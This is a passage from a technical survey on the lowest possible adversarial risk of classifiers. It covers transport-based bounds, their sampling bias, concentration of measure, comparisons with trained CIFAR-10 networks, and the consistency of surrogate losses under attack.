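The penalised risk is never above the hard-budget risk $R^*_\varepsilon$. A move longer than $\varepsilon$ incurs a penalty greater than 1 but can raise the loss on an example by at most 1, so the adversary never gains from it. A lower confidence limit for the penalised risk is therefore also a lower confidence limit for $R^*_\varepsilon$, though it can be loose.

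Under this cost, Kim and Kwon prove two central limit theorems. In one, the difference between the sample optimum and its average, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, approaches a normal distribution. The variance of that distribution is the variance of a score $g(X,Y)$ that the dual transport problem assigns to each labelled example. This theorem requires the scores to be unique. For two classes, Kim and Kwon prove that they are unique if both classes have densities and connected supports and the adversary leaves part of the mass unmatched.

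A case in which the adversary matches everything shows why the last condition matters. If both classes lie at the same point and the labels are drawn at random with equal probability, the sample optimum is the share of the smaller class. With 100 examples it is 0.46 on average, while the population value is 1/2. Because the sample optimum never exceeds the population value, its limiting distribution cannot be normal.

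This theorem describes the spread of the estimate but not its bias. The other theorem is centred at a population value, but applies to smoothed data. One adds noise with a sufficiently smooth density to both the sample and the population, and the difference between the optimal risks of the smoothed sample and the smoothed population, again multiplied by $\sqrt n$, approaches a normal distribution. The theorem requires unique scores and tails that are not too heavy. Bounded data satisfy the tail condition. Smoothing removes the dimension from the exponent because the dual problem then involves only smooth scores, whose averages converge uniformly at the rate $1/\sqrt n$.

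Without smoothing, the guarantees still depend on the dimension. Kim and Kwon bound the excess population risk of the classifier that is optimal on the sample by a constant times the $W_1$ distance between sample and population. For $n$ examples in $d \geq 3$ dimensions, this gives a rate of $n^{-1/d}$. With 4,000 examples and 784 dimensions, $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.99, so the bound gives no useful guarantee, though it does not determine how many examples training needs in practice. For bounded data near a lower-dimensional set, any number greater than both 2 and the dimension of that set can replace $d$.

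### Adding noise to the data

Smoothing can also raise the optimal risk on a sample from 0 to a positive number, but that number is the optimal risk for noisy data. Adding the same random vector to both members of each pair in any coupling of the original classes preserves their distance and gives a coupling of the smoothed classes. Smoothing therefore cannot increase $D_\varepsilon$, so it cannot lower the optimal risk. Because it can raise the risk, a lower bound for the smoothed classes need not be a lower bound for the original ones.

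The two normal classes in 784 dimensions show how large the differences can be at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1. The sample again has 2,000 examples per class.

| Noise added to each coordinate | Lowest risk of the sample | Lowest risk of the population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.7% |
| $\sigma=1$ | Practically 0 | 14.4% |
| $\sigma=20$ | At least about 17% | 47.0% |

At $\sigma=1$, the noise has doubled the population's risk, but the sampled points are still so far apart that a classifier can tell which one a noisy input came from. The sample gives a positive estimate of the risk only once the noise is comparable to the distances between points, and by then the noise has almost erased the difference between the classes. The example also shows that a $1/\sqrt n$ rate in a limit theorem does not guarantee a good estimate from 4,000 examples.

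Pydi and Jog's lower bound of 0.25 for CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ budget of 3 applies to such noisy data. They used a mixture of 10,000 normal distributions, one around each training image, with $\sigma$ equal to half the mean distance between cat and dog images. Across 3,072 pixel values, the noise moves a typical image by $\sqrt{3072}\,\sigma\approx55\sigma$, or about 28 times that mean distance. If the matched images are about the mean distance apart, the bound of 0.25 corresponds to a $\sigma$ of roughly 9 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, which would make a photograph unrecognisable.

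The bound applies only to classifiers tested on noisy images, so it does not support Pydi and Jog's conclusion that it holds for any algorithm on CIFAR-10, even one that trains on data with this noise. A classifier trained on noisy images can be tested on clean ones, and for the clean training images the lowest possible risk at this budget is 0.

The confidence bound also applies to the noisy population. The best classifier for the smoothed sample again has an average risk no higher than the lowest possible risk for the smoothed population, and replacing one image changes the sample's lowest risk by at most $1/n$. With 10,000 images, the lowest risk for new cat and dog photographs with the same noise is therefore at least 0.238 with 95% confidence. The bound for photographs without noise is still 0.

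### Modelling the class densities

One can instead estimate the class densities and calculate the risk from the estimates. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, use this idea to explain why certified training lowers accuracy so much. Certified robust accuracy is the share of examples for which a verification method proves that the classifier stays correct under every perturbation within the budget. It never exceeds the true robust accuracy, so any upper bound on true robust accuracy also applies to certified robust accuracy.

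Zhang and Sun start from the observation that some images have uncertain labels, and show a picture that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. If $p(k\mid x)$ is the probability that an image $x$ belongs to class $k$, the Bayes risk is the average of $1-\max_k p(k\mid x)$. They then spread each input uniformly over the ball that the adversary can reach, and consider the Bayes risk of the resulting distribution.

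This gives a valid lower bound if the densities are correct, because a uniformly random perturbation is one of the adversary's options, but it can be a weak one. For the point and the interval at a budget of 0.3, the random perturbation spreads class 1 over the interval from −0.3 to 0.3, where it overlaps with 0.3 of the mass of class 0. The Bayes risk is then 0.15, half the risk under the best attack. The gap is wider in high dimensions because random directions rarely point towards the other class. For the two normal classes in 784 dimensions, random perturbations of length up to 1 leave the Bayes risk at 0.62%, while the adversary can raise it to 6.7%.

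For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun calculate an upper limit of 67.49% on certified robust accuracy, using an analysis that also accounts for the boundaries between classes. Published methods had improved from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. The limit falls as the perturbation budget grows, so it should only be compared with results at the same budget. Zhang and Sun mention that certified training at a budget of 8/255 can reduce accuracy by up to 60%, so the 62.84% was presumably achieved at a smaller budget.

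The limit is above the best result in the comparison, but this is a weak consistency check because a limit of 90% would pass it too. The limit depends almost entirely on the density model. If no training image occurs with two labels, the data alone give a Bayes risk of 0. The estimated overlap between the classes therefore depends on how the model fills the space between the images, and the confidence bound covers sampling error but not errors in the model. A model that spreads the classes too widely makes the limit too low. A single classifier with a true certified accuracy above 67.49% on the same population and at the same budget would prove that the limit is too low.

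### Concentration of measure

In high dimensions, a region that contains little probability can be close to almost all of it. For a normal distribution with covariance $\sigma^2I$ and an $\ell_2$ adversary, Gaussian isoperimetry makes this exact. If a classifier's error region has probability $Q(a)$ under the class, then the adversary can cause errors on a share of at least

$$Q\!\left(a-\frac\varepsilon\sigma\right)$$

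of the class. An ordinary error of 1% is $Q(2.33)$. At a budget of $2.33\sigma$ the error is therefore at least $Q(0)=50\%$, and at twice that budget it is at least 99%.

Among regions of equal mass, half-spaces grow the least when enlarged. The half-space where the first coordinate exceeds $2.33\sigma$ has a mass of 1%, and enlarging it by $2.33\sigma$ gives the region where that coordinate exceeds 0, which has a mass of 50%. Jog states isoperimetry in terms of Gaussian surface area, the rate at which a region's mass grows with the budget. Half-spaces have the smallest surface area for their mass. For a half-space of mass $Q(a)$, it is $\varphi(a)/\sigma$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. Any other region that starts at 1% grows at least as fast at each mass, so it reaches 50% with a budget of at most $2.33\sigma$.

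The region grows slowly at first, at a rate of $0.027/\sigma$ when its size is 1%, and fastest at 50%, where the rate is $0.40/\sigma$. Making the classifier more accurate delays the collapse only slightly.

| Ordinary error on the class | Budget at which the error reaches at least 50% |
|---|---|
| 10% | $1.28\sigma$ |
| 1% | $2.33\sigma$ |
| 0.01% | $3.72\sigma$ |
| One in a million | $4.75\sigma$ |
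| 0 | No bound |

None of these budgets depends on the dimension, but a typical input's distance from its class mean grows with it. In 784 dimensions, that distance is about $28\sigma$, twelve times a budget of $2.33\sigma$. For two normal classes with the same covariance, the bound is exact for the best classifier. In the example with means 5 apart, this classifier misclassifies 0.62% of each class without an adversary and 6.7% at a budget of 1, as the formula predicts.

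A classifier without ordinary errors has an empty error region, so enlarging that region adds nothing. Dohmatob uses this point to distinguish the transport results from earlier work, including his own 2019 paper, that derived adversarial vulnerability from a nonzero test error. The transport bound also applies to classifiers without ordinary errors. Such a classifier exists for the two parallel segments, and the adversary still forces a risk of 1/2.

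A bound that holds for every classifier requires a lower bound on the Bayes risk. Suppose that both classes are normal with covariance $\sigma^2I$ and that the Bayes risk is at least 1%. Every classifier then misclassifies at least 1% of one of the classes, and an adversary with a budget of $2.33\sigma$ can cause errors on at least half of that class. With equal priors, the robust risk is therefore at least 1/4. For images, though, the Bayes risk is unknown, and estimating it again requires the density model.

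Dohmatob's bounds for light tails do not need an ordinary error, but they take effect only at larger budgets. For two normal classes with $d$ coordinates and an $\ell_\infty$ adversary, his argument with the threshold $2\varepsilon$ gives

$$R^*_\varepsilon\ge\tfrac12-2d\,e^{-(\varepsilon-\Delta)^2/(2\sigma^2)} \qquad(\varepsilon\ge\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is half the $\ell_\infty$ distance between the means. For 784 coordinates, the bound reaches 0.49 at a budget of $\Delta+4.9\sigma$. The exact solution is 1/2 from a budget of $\Delta$ onwards. In exchange for this loss, the argument works for any two classes whose tails are equally light.

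Real images are not normally distributed, so one would have to measure how quickly regions of a given mass grow, by searching the data for a region that contains, say, 1% of the images and gains as few others as possible when enlarged. If any region is allowed, the search can choose tiny balls around the 1% of images that are farthest from all others. As long as no other image lies within the budget, the enlarged region still contains exactly 1% of the sample, and the measurement has the same downward bias as the sample optimum. Restricting the search to simple shapes, such as half-spaces or a few large balls, reduces this bias, but the bound then applies only to classifiers whose errors form regions of that shape.

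## Judging a trained classifier against the lowest possible risk

The avoidable part of a trained classifier's robust risk is the amount by which it exceeds the lowest possible robust risk on the same data. If a network's robust risk is 26%, better training can lower it by at most one percentage point when the lowest possible risk is 25%, but all 26 points are avoidable when the lowest possible risk is 0.

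### How to make the comparison

The trained classifier's risk and the lowest possible risk have to refer to the same images, classes, norm and budget. It is easy to break this rule by comparing the lowest possible risk for two classes of training images with a network's error on ten classes of test images.

The matching or the linear programme gives the lowest possible risk, but the classifier's own robust risk is harder to find. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) points out that computing a network's robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard in general, so in practice one computes lower and upper bounds on the risk. The fraction of examples on which an attack finds an error is a lower bound. The fraction without a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within the budget causes an error, is an upper bound.

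*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* certifies robustness using 1-Lipschitz networks, whose vector of class scores changes by no more than the input does. If both changes are measured in Euclidean distance, a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ changes the difference between two scores by at most $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$. No such perturbation can therefore cause a misclassification if the correct class's score exceeds every other score by more than $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$.

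In the matching example, class 1 contains 0, 1, 2 and 6, class 0 contains 1.5, 2.5, 5 and 9, and the budget is 0.5. Suppose training has produced a classifier that gives label 1 to everything below 2.25.

| Quantity | Value | Examples counted as errors |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 3/8 | |
| Errors found by an attack that only moves points to the right | 3/8 | 1.5, 2, 6 |
| True robust risk | 4/8 | 1.5, 2, 2.5, 6 |
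| Upper bound from a loose certificate | 5/8 | 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 6 |

(The certificate uses the score $2.25-x$ but assumes that the score can change four times as fast as it really does, so it covers only examples with a score above 2 or below −2.)

The weak attack wrongly makes this classifier look optimal. An even weaker attack that left every point in place would give a risk of 2/8, which is below the lowest possible risk. Such a result always means that the attack missed errors or that the two calculations used different settings.

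For the population, the measured gap tends to be too large, because the floor of a sample is too low on average.

### The gap in 2019

Bhagoji and colleagues compared the risk of trained networks with the lowest possible risk for classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 under the $\ell_2$ norm. They used adversarial training, which attacks each training example and trains the network on the altered version. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step that increases the loss and returns to the ball of allowed perturbations whenever a step leaves it. On unperturbed images, a small three-layer network reached 99.9% accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, reached 97% on CIFAR-10.

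The networks' error was above the lowest possible risk even where training converged, and the gap grew with the attack budget. Training no longer converged beyond a budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Bhagoji and colleagues believe that beyond these budgets a large share of the attacked images lies close to the decision boundary.

Calculations from 2021 put the lowest possible risk on Fashion-MNIST between 0.09 and 0.29 at a perturbation budget of 4.8, so the data account for part of a trained classifier's risk. For cats and horses in CIFAR-10, the lowest possible risk stays at 0 up to a budget of about 4, so the data don't explain a classifier's risk up to that budget.

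Bhagoji and colleagues attacked the same training images from which they had computed the floor. A shortage of examples therefore cannot explain this gap, since the networks failed on the kind of images they had trained on. Stronger attacks might have found more errors, which would widen the gap.

### How far apart image classes are

Most work on robust image classifiers uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between images of different classes in four collections, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. One of these, Restricted ImageNet, contains photographs from some of the classes of ImageNet, a large photo collection. The last column is half the smallest distance between training images of different classes. For any budget below this value, the lowest possible risk on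 the training set is 0.

| Data set | Usual budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Floor is 0 below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The usual budgets are well below these limits. Yang and colleagues summarise the distances as 3 to 7 times the usual budget, but for Restricted ImageNet the ratio is 36. For SVHN, they calculated the distance of 0.094 after removing three of the 73,257 training examples: two copies of one image with different labels, and one very noisy image. Including these would raise the lowest possible risk by at most 0.004 percentage points.

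These distances cover all classes at once, and they also determine the lowest possible risk when there are more than two classes. Yang and colleagues prove that the separation argument for two classes works for any number of them. If all classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is robustly correct on every example at budgets below $r$.

The theorem requires distances between whole classes, but the measured distances are between samples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that close pairs from different classes must be rare enough not to appear in the test sets, so they still expect high robust accuracy there. This is a reasonable argument that a good classifier exists, but a learner has to find it from the training images. A test image can be far from every training image of the wrong class and equally far from every training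 image of its own.

### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

The standard robustness test for CIFAR-10 uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% accuracy on this test in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The previous best on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, was 71%. Later models may have done better. The best ordinary networks are close to 100% accurate when there is no attack.

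The 74% took 300 million synthetic images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. To see how much further this approach could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on synthetic data of varying amount and quality, and fitted the loss with a formula that, for perfect synthetic data, has the form

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{M^{b}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $M$ the number of training images, and $A$, $B$, $E$, $a$ and $b$ are constants. As $N$ and $M$ grow, only $E$ remains, and it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. They also asked people to classify attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy under this attack is also about 90%.

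| | Robust risk at 8/255 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Floor for the training images | 0 | Measured distances |
| Best network of 2024 | At least 26% | AutoAttack on test images |
| Limit of larger networks and more data | About 10% | Extrapolated formula |
| People | About 10% | Small study |

The lowest possible risk in the table is for training images, while the network's risk is for test images. This difference hardly matters, because the test set is very unlikely to contain two images from different classes that are closer than 16/255. The closest such pair in the CIFAR-10 training set is 54/255 apart, and the test set has a fifth as many images, so it has about a twenty-fifth as many pairs from different classes.

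The constant $E$ estimates the limit for one type of network with one training method. Another method could have a lower limit, so $E$ is not a lower bound of the kind the transport formula gives. The estimate is also a long extrapolation. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that matching human performance this way would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors they consider.

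An accuracy of 74% also exceeds the 67.49% limit that Zhang and Sun derived from a density model, probably for a smaller budget. Either AutoAttack misses many errors or the density model makes the classes overlap too much.

### Limits of the classifier family

One can split the gap between a trained classifier $h$ and the floor by inserting the best classifier in the family $\mathcal H$ from which the training method chooses:

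$$R_\varepsilon(h)-R^*_\varepsilon=\Big[\inf_{g\in\mathcal H}R_\varepsilon(g)-R^*_\varepsilon\Big]+\Big[R_\varepsilon(h)-\inf_{g\in\mathcal H}R_\varepsilon(g)\Big].$$

The first bracket is the extra risk that comes from restricting the family of classifiers, and more data or training cannot remove it. Suppose class 1 has half its mass at 0 and half at 10, class 0 lies at 5, and the adversary's budget is 1. The lowest possible risk is 0, but a classifier with a single threshold has a risk of at least 1/4 because it cannot put 0 and 10 on one side and 5 on the other.

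Methods that make certificates easier can restrict the family in this way. Randomised smoothing, for example, labels an input by adding normal noise many times and taking the base classifier's most frequent answer. In an example from Głuch and Urbanke, two classes fill two discs of radius 1 whose centres are 4 apart. The base classifier gives one label inside the left disc and the other label everywhere else, so it makes no errors. If the noise is large enough, even a point at the centre of the left disc lands outside it most of the time. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer everywhere and has a risk of 1/2, although the floor is 0 at every budget below 1. (They give a standard deviation of 1.48 as sufficient, but in the plane 0.85 is already enough.)

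The evidence is against this being the main explanation for ordinary networks. Yang and colleagues constructed networks that are both accurate and robust on some of their data sets, so networks can represent such classifiers. They also found that networks trained with three robust methods had much higher robust accuracy on training images than on test images, whereas a family of networks that was too small would do badly on both sets of images. Size does play some part, since larger networks did better in Bartoldson and colleagues' experiments.

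### Too few examples

Learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. Schmidt and colleagues proved this in 2018 for two normally distributed classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and identity covariance, and Bhagoji and colleagues later found a formula for the lowest risk any learner can reach from $n$ examples.

The learner does not know $\mu$, only that each of its $d$ coordinates comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/m$. With labels $y_i=\pm1$, its best estimate after $n$ examples is

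$$\hat\mu=\frac1{m+n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_ix_i.$$

The learner's problem is then the known-means problem with $\hat\mu$ in place of $\mu$, so the optimal rule against an $\ell_\infty$ adversary is again linear with soft thresholding. The table shows the result for 784 coordinates, $m=28$ and a budget of 0.1.

| Training examples | Lowest ordinary error | Lowest robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 49% |
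| 10 | 0.4% | 16% |
| 100 | Below 0.001% | 0.3% |
| Unlimited | Below 0.001% | 0.05% |

(These figures include the learner's remaining uncertainty about $\mu$, which adds $1/(m+n)$ to the variance of the next example. The proof by Bhagoji and colleagues leaves this term out, which makes little difference unless $m+n$ is small.)

With one example, the estimate is a little better than noise in each coordinate. The ordinary learner can add up these 784 weak signals, but almost all of them are smaller than 0.1, so the adversary removes them. When $n$ is small compared with $m$, the coordinates of $\hat\mu$ have a typical size of $\sqrt n/m$. Schmidt and colleagues let $m$ grow like $\sqrt d$, so $n$ must grow roughly like $\varepsilon^2d$ before typical coordinates reach the budget. The length of $\hat\mu$, which determines the ordinary error, is about $\sqrt{dn}/m$. This does not depend on $d$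 in their setting, so a fixed number of examples is enough for ordinary accuracy. Their lower and upper bounds on the number of examples needed for robustness differed by a factor of $\log d$, and the exact formula closes this gap.

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that more training data can increase the gap between robust and ordinary classifiers. They measure this gap as the difference in loss on unperturbed test data, not as distance from the lowest possible robust risk, so their result doesn't show that more data moves a robust classifier further from that minimum.

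Their model also has two normal classes, and its loss is $-y\,w^\top x$, with every weight between −1 and 1. The ordinary learner gives each coordinate a weight of 1 or −1, depending on the sign of its sample mean. The robust learner does the same if the absolute value of the sample mean exceeds the budget, and otherwise sets the weight to 0. The average gap for a single coordinate with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 is as follows.

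| Training examples | Gap at a budget of 0.5 | Gap at a budget of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

At a budget of 0.5, both learners end up with a weight of 1, and the gap rises before falling to 0. At a budget of 1.5, the coordinate is useless under attack, so with more data the robust learner's weight tends to 0 while the ordinary learner's tends to 1. The gap therefore tends to 1, the mean of the coordinate. (The theorem of Chen and colleagues gives twice this limit, which would require the robust learner to choose a weight of −1, but a weight of 0 has a lower robust loss.) The robust classifier moves away from the ordinary one in this case because it is approaching its own optimum.

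For images, a shortage of examples explains a good part of the gap on test data. Yang and colleagues narrowed the difference between training and test results by adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* also attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise. The fitted formula of Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that more synthetic data would help slowly and then not at all.

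### Perturbations that change the true label

Some attacked images look like another class. Bartoldson and colleagues show a test image of a horse that people no longer call a horse after the attack. They estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. If so, such images account for roughly 10 of the network's 26 percentage points of error, and the other 16 are errors people would not make.

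Constant-in-the-ball risk still counts the 10 points as errors, whereas exact-in-the-ball risk would not penalise a network for giving such an image its new label. Bartoldson and colleagues propose instead changing the attack to produce only images that still fit the original label. This gives the adversary fewer options, so it can lower the lowest possible risk but not raise it.

A change of 8/255 can turn a horse into something else, even though the closest training images of different classes are 54/255 apart, because the altered horse doesn't have to be near any other training image. With only 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions, most of the places where a deer could appear contain no training image.

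The human study does not prove that the population floor is 10%, either. For an error to be unavoidable, the other class has to produce images within 16/255 of the original, but people can label an altered image even if no camera would ever take a picture like it. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because the attack was aimed at a network, and one aimed at people might fool them more often. The study was also small, and its 90% could match the scaling formula's 90% by coincidence.

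### When the training loss leads to the wrong classifier

Training minimises a surrogate loss, but a low surrogate loss does not always mean a low robust risk. Suppose a network gives each input $x$ a score $f(x)$ and predicts class 1 when the score is positive. The loss is $\phi(f(x))$ for class 1 and $\phi(-f(x))$ for class 0, where $\phi$ is a decreasing function. Two convex examples are the hinge loss $\phi(t)=\max(0,1-t)$ and the logistic loss $\phi(t)=\ln(1+e^{-t})$, which is cross-entropy written in terms of the score.

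A loss is consistent if, for every sequence of scores whose surrogate risk approaches its minimum, the classification risk also approaches its minimum. Without an adversary, a convex loss is consistent exactly when its slope at 0 is negative, as it is for both examples. With an adversary, no convex loss is consistent for all distributions. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* illustrates this with an example from earlier work, in which both classes are uniform on the same ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the origin, and the score is $-1/n$ at the origin and $1/n$ everywhere else.

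The two classes have the same distribution, so the lowest possible hinge loss is 1, achieved by a score of 0 everywhere. The example classifier's worst-case hinge loss is $1+1/n$, which approaches this minimum as $n$ grows. But the adversary can move every class 1 example to the origin, where the classifier assigns label 0, and the classifier already assigns label 1 to almost every class 0 example. The robust risk is therefore 1 for every $n$, while a constant classifier has a risk of 1/2.

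The cause is that scores near 0 cost a convex loss nothing extra when the two labels are equally likely, and their signs can then vary arbitrarily from point to point. Without an adversary this is harmless, because either label is equally good at such a point. An adversary can exploit every change of sign. A loss avoids the problem if some $t$ satisfies

$$\tfrac12\big(\phi(t)+\phi(-t)\big)<\phi(0),$$

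so that committing to either label is cheaper than staying at 0. The ramp $\min(1,\max(0,1-t))$ does this, with 1/2 on the left at $t=1$ and 1 on the right. Convexity rules it out, because the average of a convex function at $t$ and $-t$ is never below its value at 0.

Identical classes are an extreme case, and convex losses are often consistent under attack. If the classes have densities, a convex loss that is consistent without an adversary stays consistent under attack exactly when the optimal robust classifier is unique up to degeneracy. An equivalent condition is that, after some optimal attack, the inputs at which both labels are equally likely have total probability 0. For two normal classes with the same variance, *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* shows that uniqueness holds at budgets below half the distance between the means. At budgets of half that distance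 or more, uniqueness fails because always answering 0 and always answering 1 are both optimal.

Uniqueness can also fail at every positive budget. In another example from *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, the inputs are uniform on [−1, 1], and the probability of class 1 is 1/4 to the left of 0 and 3/4 to the right. For a budget $\varepsilon$ of up to 1/3, every threshold between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ is optimal, with a risk of $\tfrac14+\tfrac34\varepsilon$, which is 0.40 at a budget of 0.2. At that budget, the surrogate risk is lowest when the score is 0 between −0.2 and 0.2. If the scores there are instead tiny but have the wrong signs (positive on the left, negative on the right), the surrogate risk can still be arbitrarily close to its minimum. The adversary can then cause errors on all examples between −0.4 and 0.4 and on the minority class elsewhere,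 so the robust risk is 0.55, which is worse than always giving the same label.

Consistency concerns only the limit. The 2025 bounds in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* add how low the robust risk must be when the surrogate risk is still some way above its minimum. When the floor is 0, the bound is simple and holds for convex losses too:

$$R_\varepsilon(f)\le\frac{1}{\phi(0)}\times\text{(worst-case surrogate risk of } f).$$

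If the adversary can cause an error on an example, it can push the score to the wrong side of 0, where the loss is at least $\phi(0)$. For the logistic loss, $\phi(0)=\ln2$, so an average worst-case loss of 0.1 guarantees a robust risk of at most $0.1/\ln2\approx0.144$. The same argument works for cross-entropy with ten classes, because when the classifier is wrong, it gives the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss is at least $\ln2$.

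When the floor is positive, the bound depends on how decisive the class probabilities remain under attack. Suppose that after an optimal attack, the probability of class 1 is at least $\alpha$ away from 1/2 everywhere. Then

$$R_\varepsilon(f)-R^*_\varepsilon\le\frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\phi(0)-C\big(\tfrac12-\alpha\big)}\times\text{(excess surrogate risk)},$$

where $C(\eta)$ is the lowest average loss at a point where class 1 has probability $\eta$. For the uniform example, this fails because of the region in the middle. If one pulls the two halves apart so that an empty gap of at least $2\varepsilon$ separates them, the best attack is to do nothing and $\alpha$ is 1/4. The factor in front of the excess surrogate risk is then 5.2 for the hinge loss and 20 for the logistic loss. An excess logistic loss of 0.01 therefore still allows an excess robust risk of 0.20.

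Another bound applies when the optimal classifier is unique but some inputs have class probabilities arbitrarily close to 1/2 under attack. Two normally distributed classes are an example, and the bound gets weaker as the attack budget approaches half the distance between their means. Whether any of these bounds can be improved is an open problem.

For CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the lowest possible robust risk on the training images is 0. Driving the worst-case cross-entropy on those images to 0 would also drive their robust risk to 0, so any robust errors that remain on them after training come from failing to minimise the cross-entropy, not from using it as a surrogate. The choice of surrogate could still matter on the population, because the lowest possible robust risk there may be positive.

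### Reading a robust accuracy of 74%

If the 74% on CIFAR-10 were a certified accuracy, the robust risk on the 10,000 test images would be at most 26%. If the images were also independent draws and nobody used them to choose the network, the robust risk for the population would be at most 27.2% with 95% confidence.

For any classifier with robust error rates $E_i$ and $E_j$ on classes $i$ and $j$, the threshold transport cost between the classes is at least $1-E_i-E_j$. Because the ten classes are equally common, $E_i+E_j$ for the trained classifier averages at most 0.544 over the 45 pairs of classes. On average, any coupling of two classes would then pair at least 45% of one class with points in the other that are more than 16/255 away in $\ell_\infty$ distance. The average total variation distance would also be at least 0.45, and the average $W_1$ distance at least $0.45\times16/255$, or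 about 0.028.

An average gives little information about any one pair of classes. If the network had robust error rates of 45% on cats and 40% on dogs, the cost for that pair would be at least 0.15. If both rates were 50% or more, the result would not rule out that an adversary can make cats and dogs completely indistinguishable. Conclusions about particular classes require the error rate of each class, which a single accuracy figure does not provide.

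The 74% robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack, which can miss errors, so the true robust risk could be higher than 26%, and none of these bounds is proven. They can be expected to hold if AutoAttack's four attacks found nearly all the errors. For the images in the dataset, the measured distances already prove more than a certificate could, because no two training images of different classes are within 16/255 of each other.

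For new photographs, the lowest possible risk could be anywhere from 0 to the network's own true risk. Conflicts between classes in a much larger sample of real images would raise the lower end of this range, and a classifier with higher certified accuracy would bring down the upper end.
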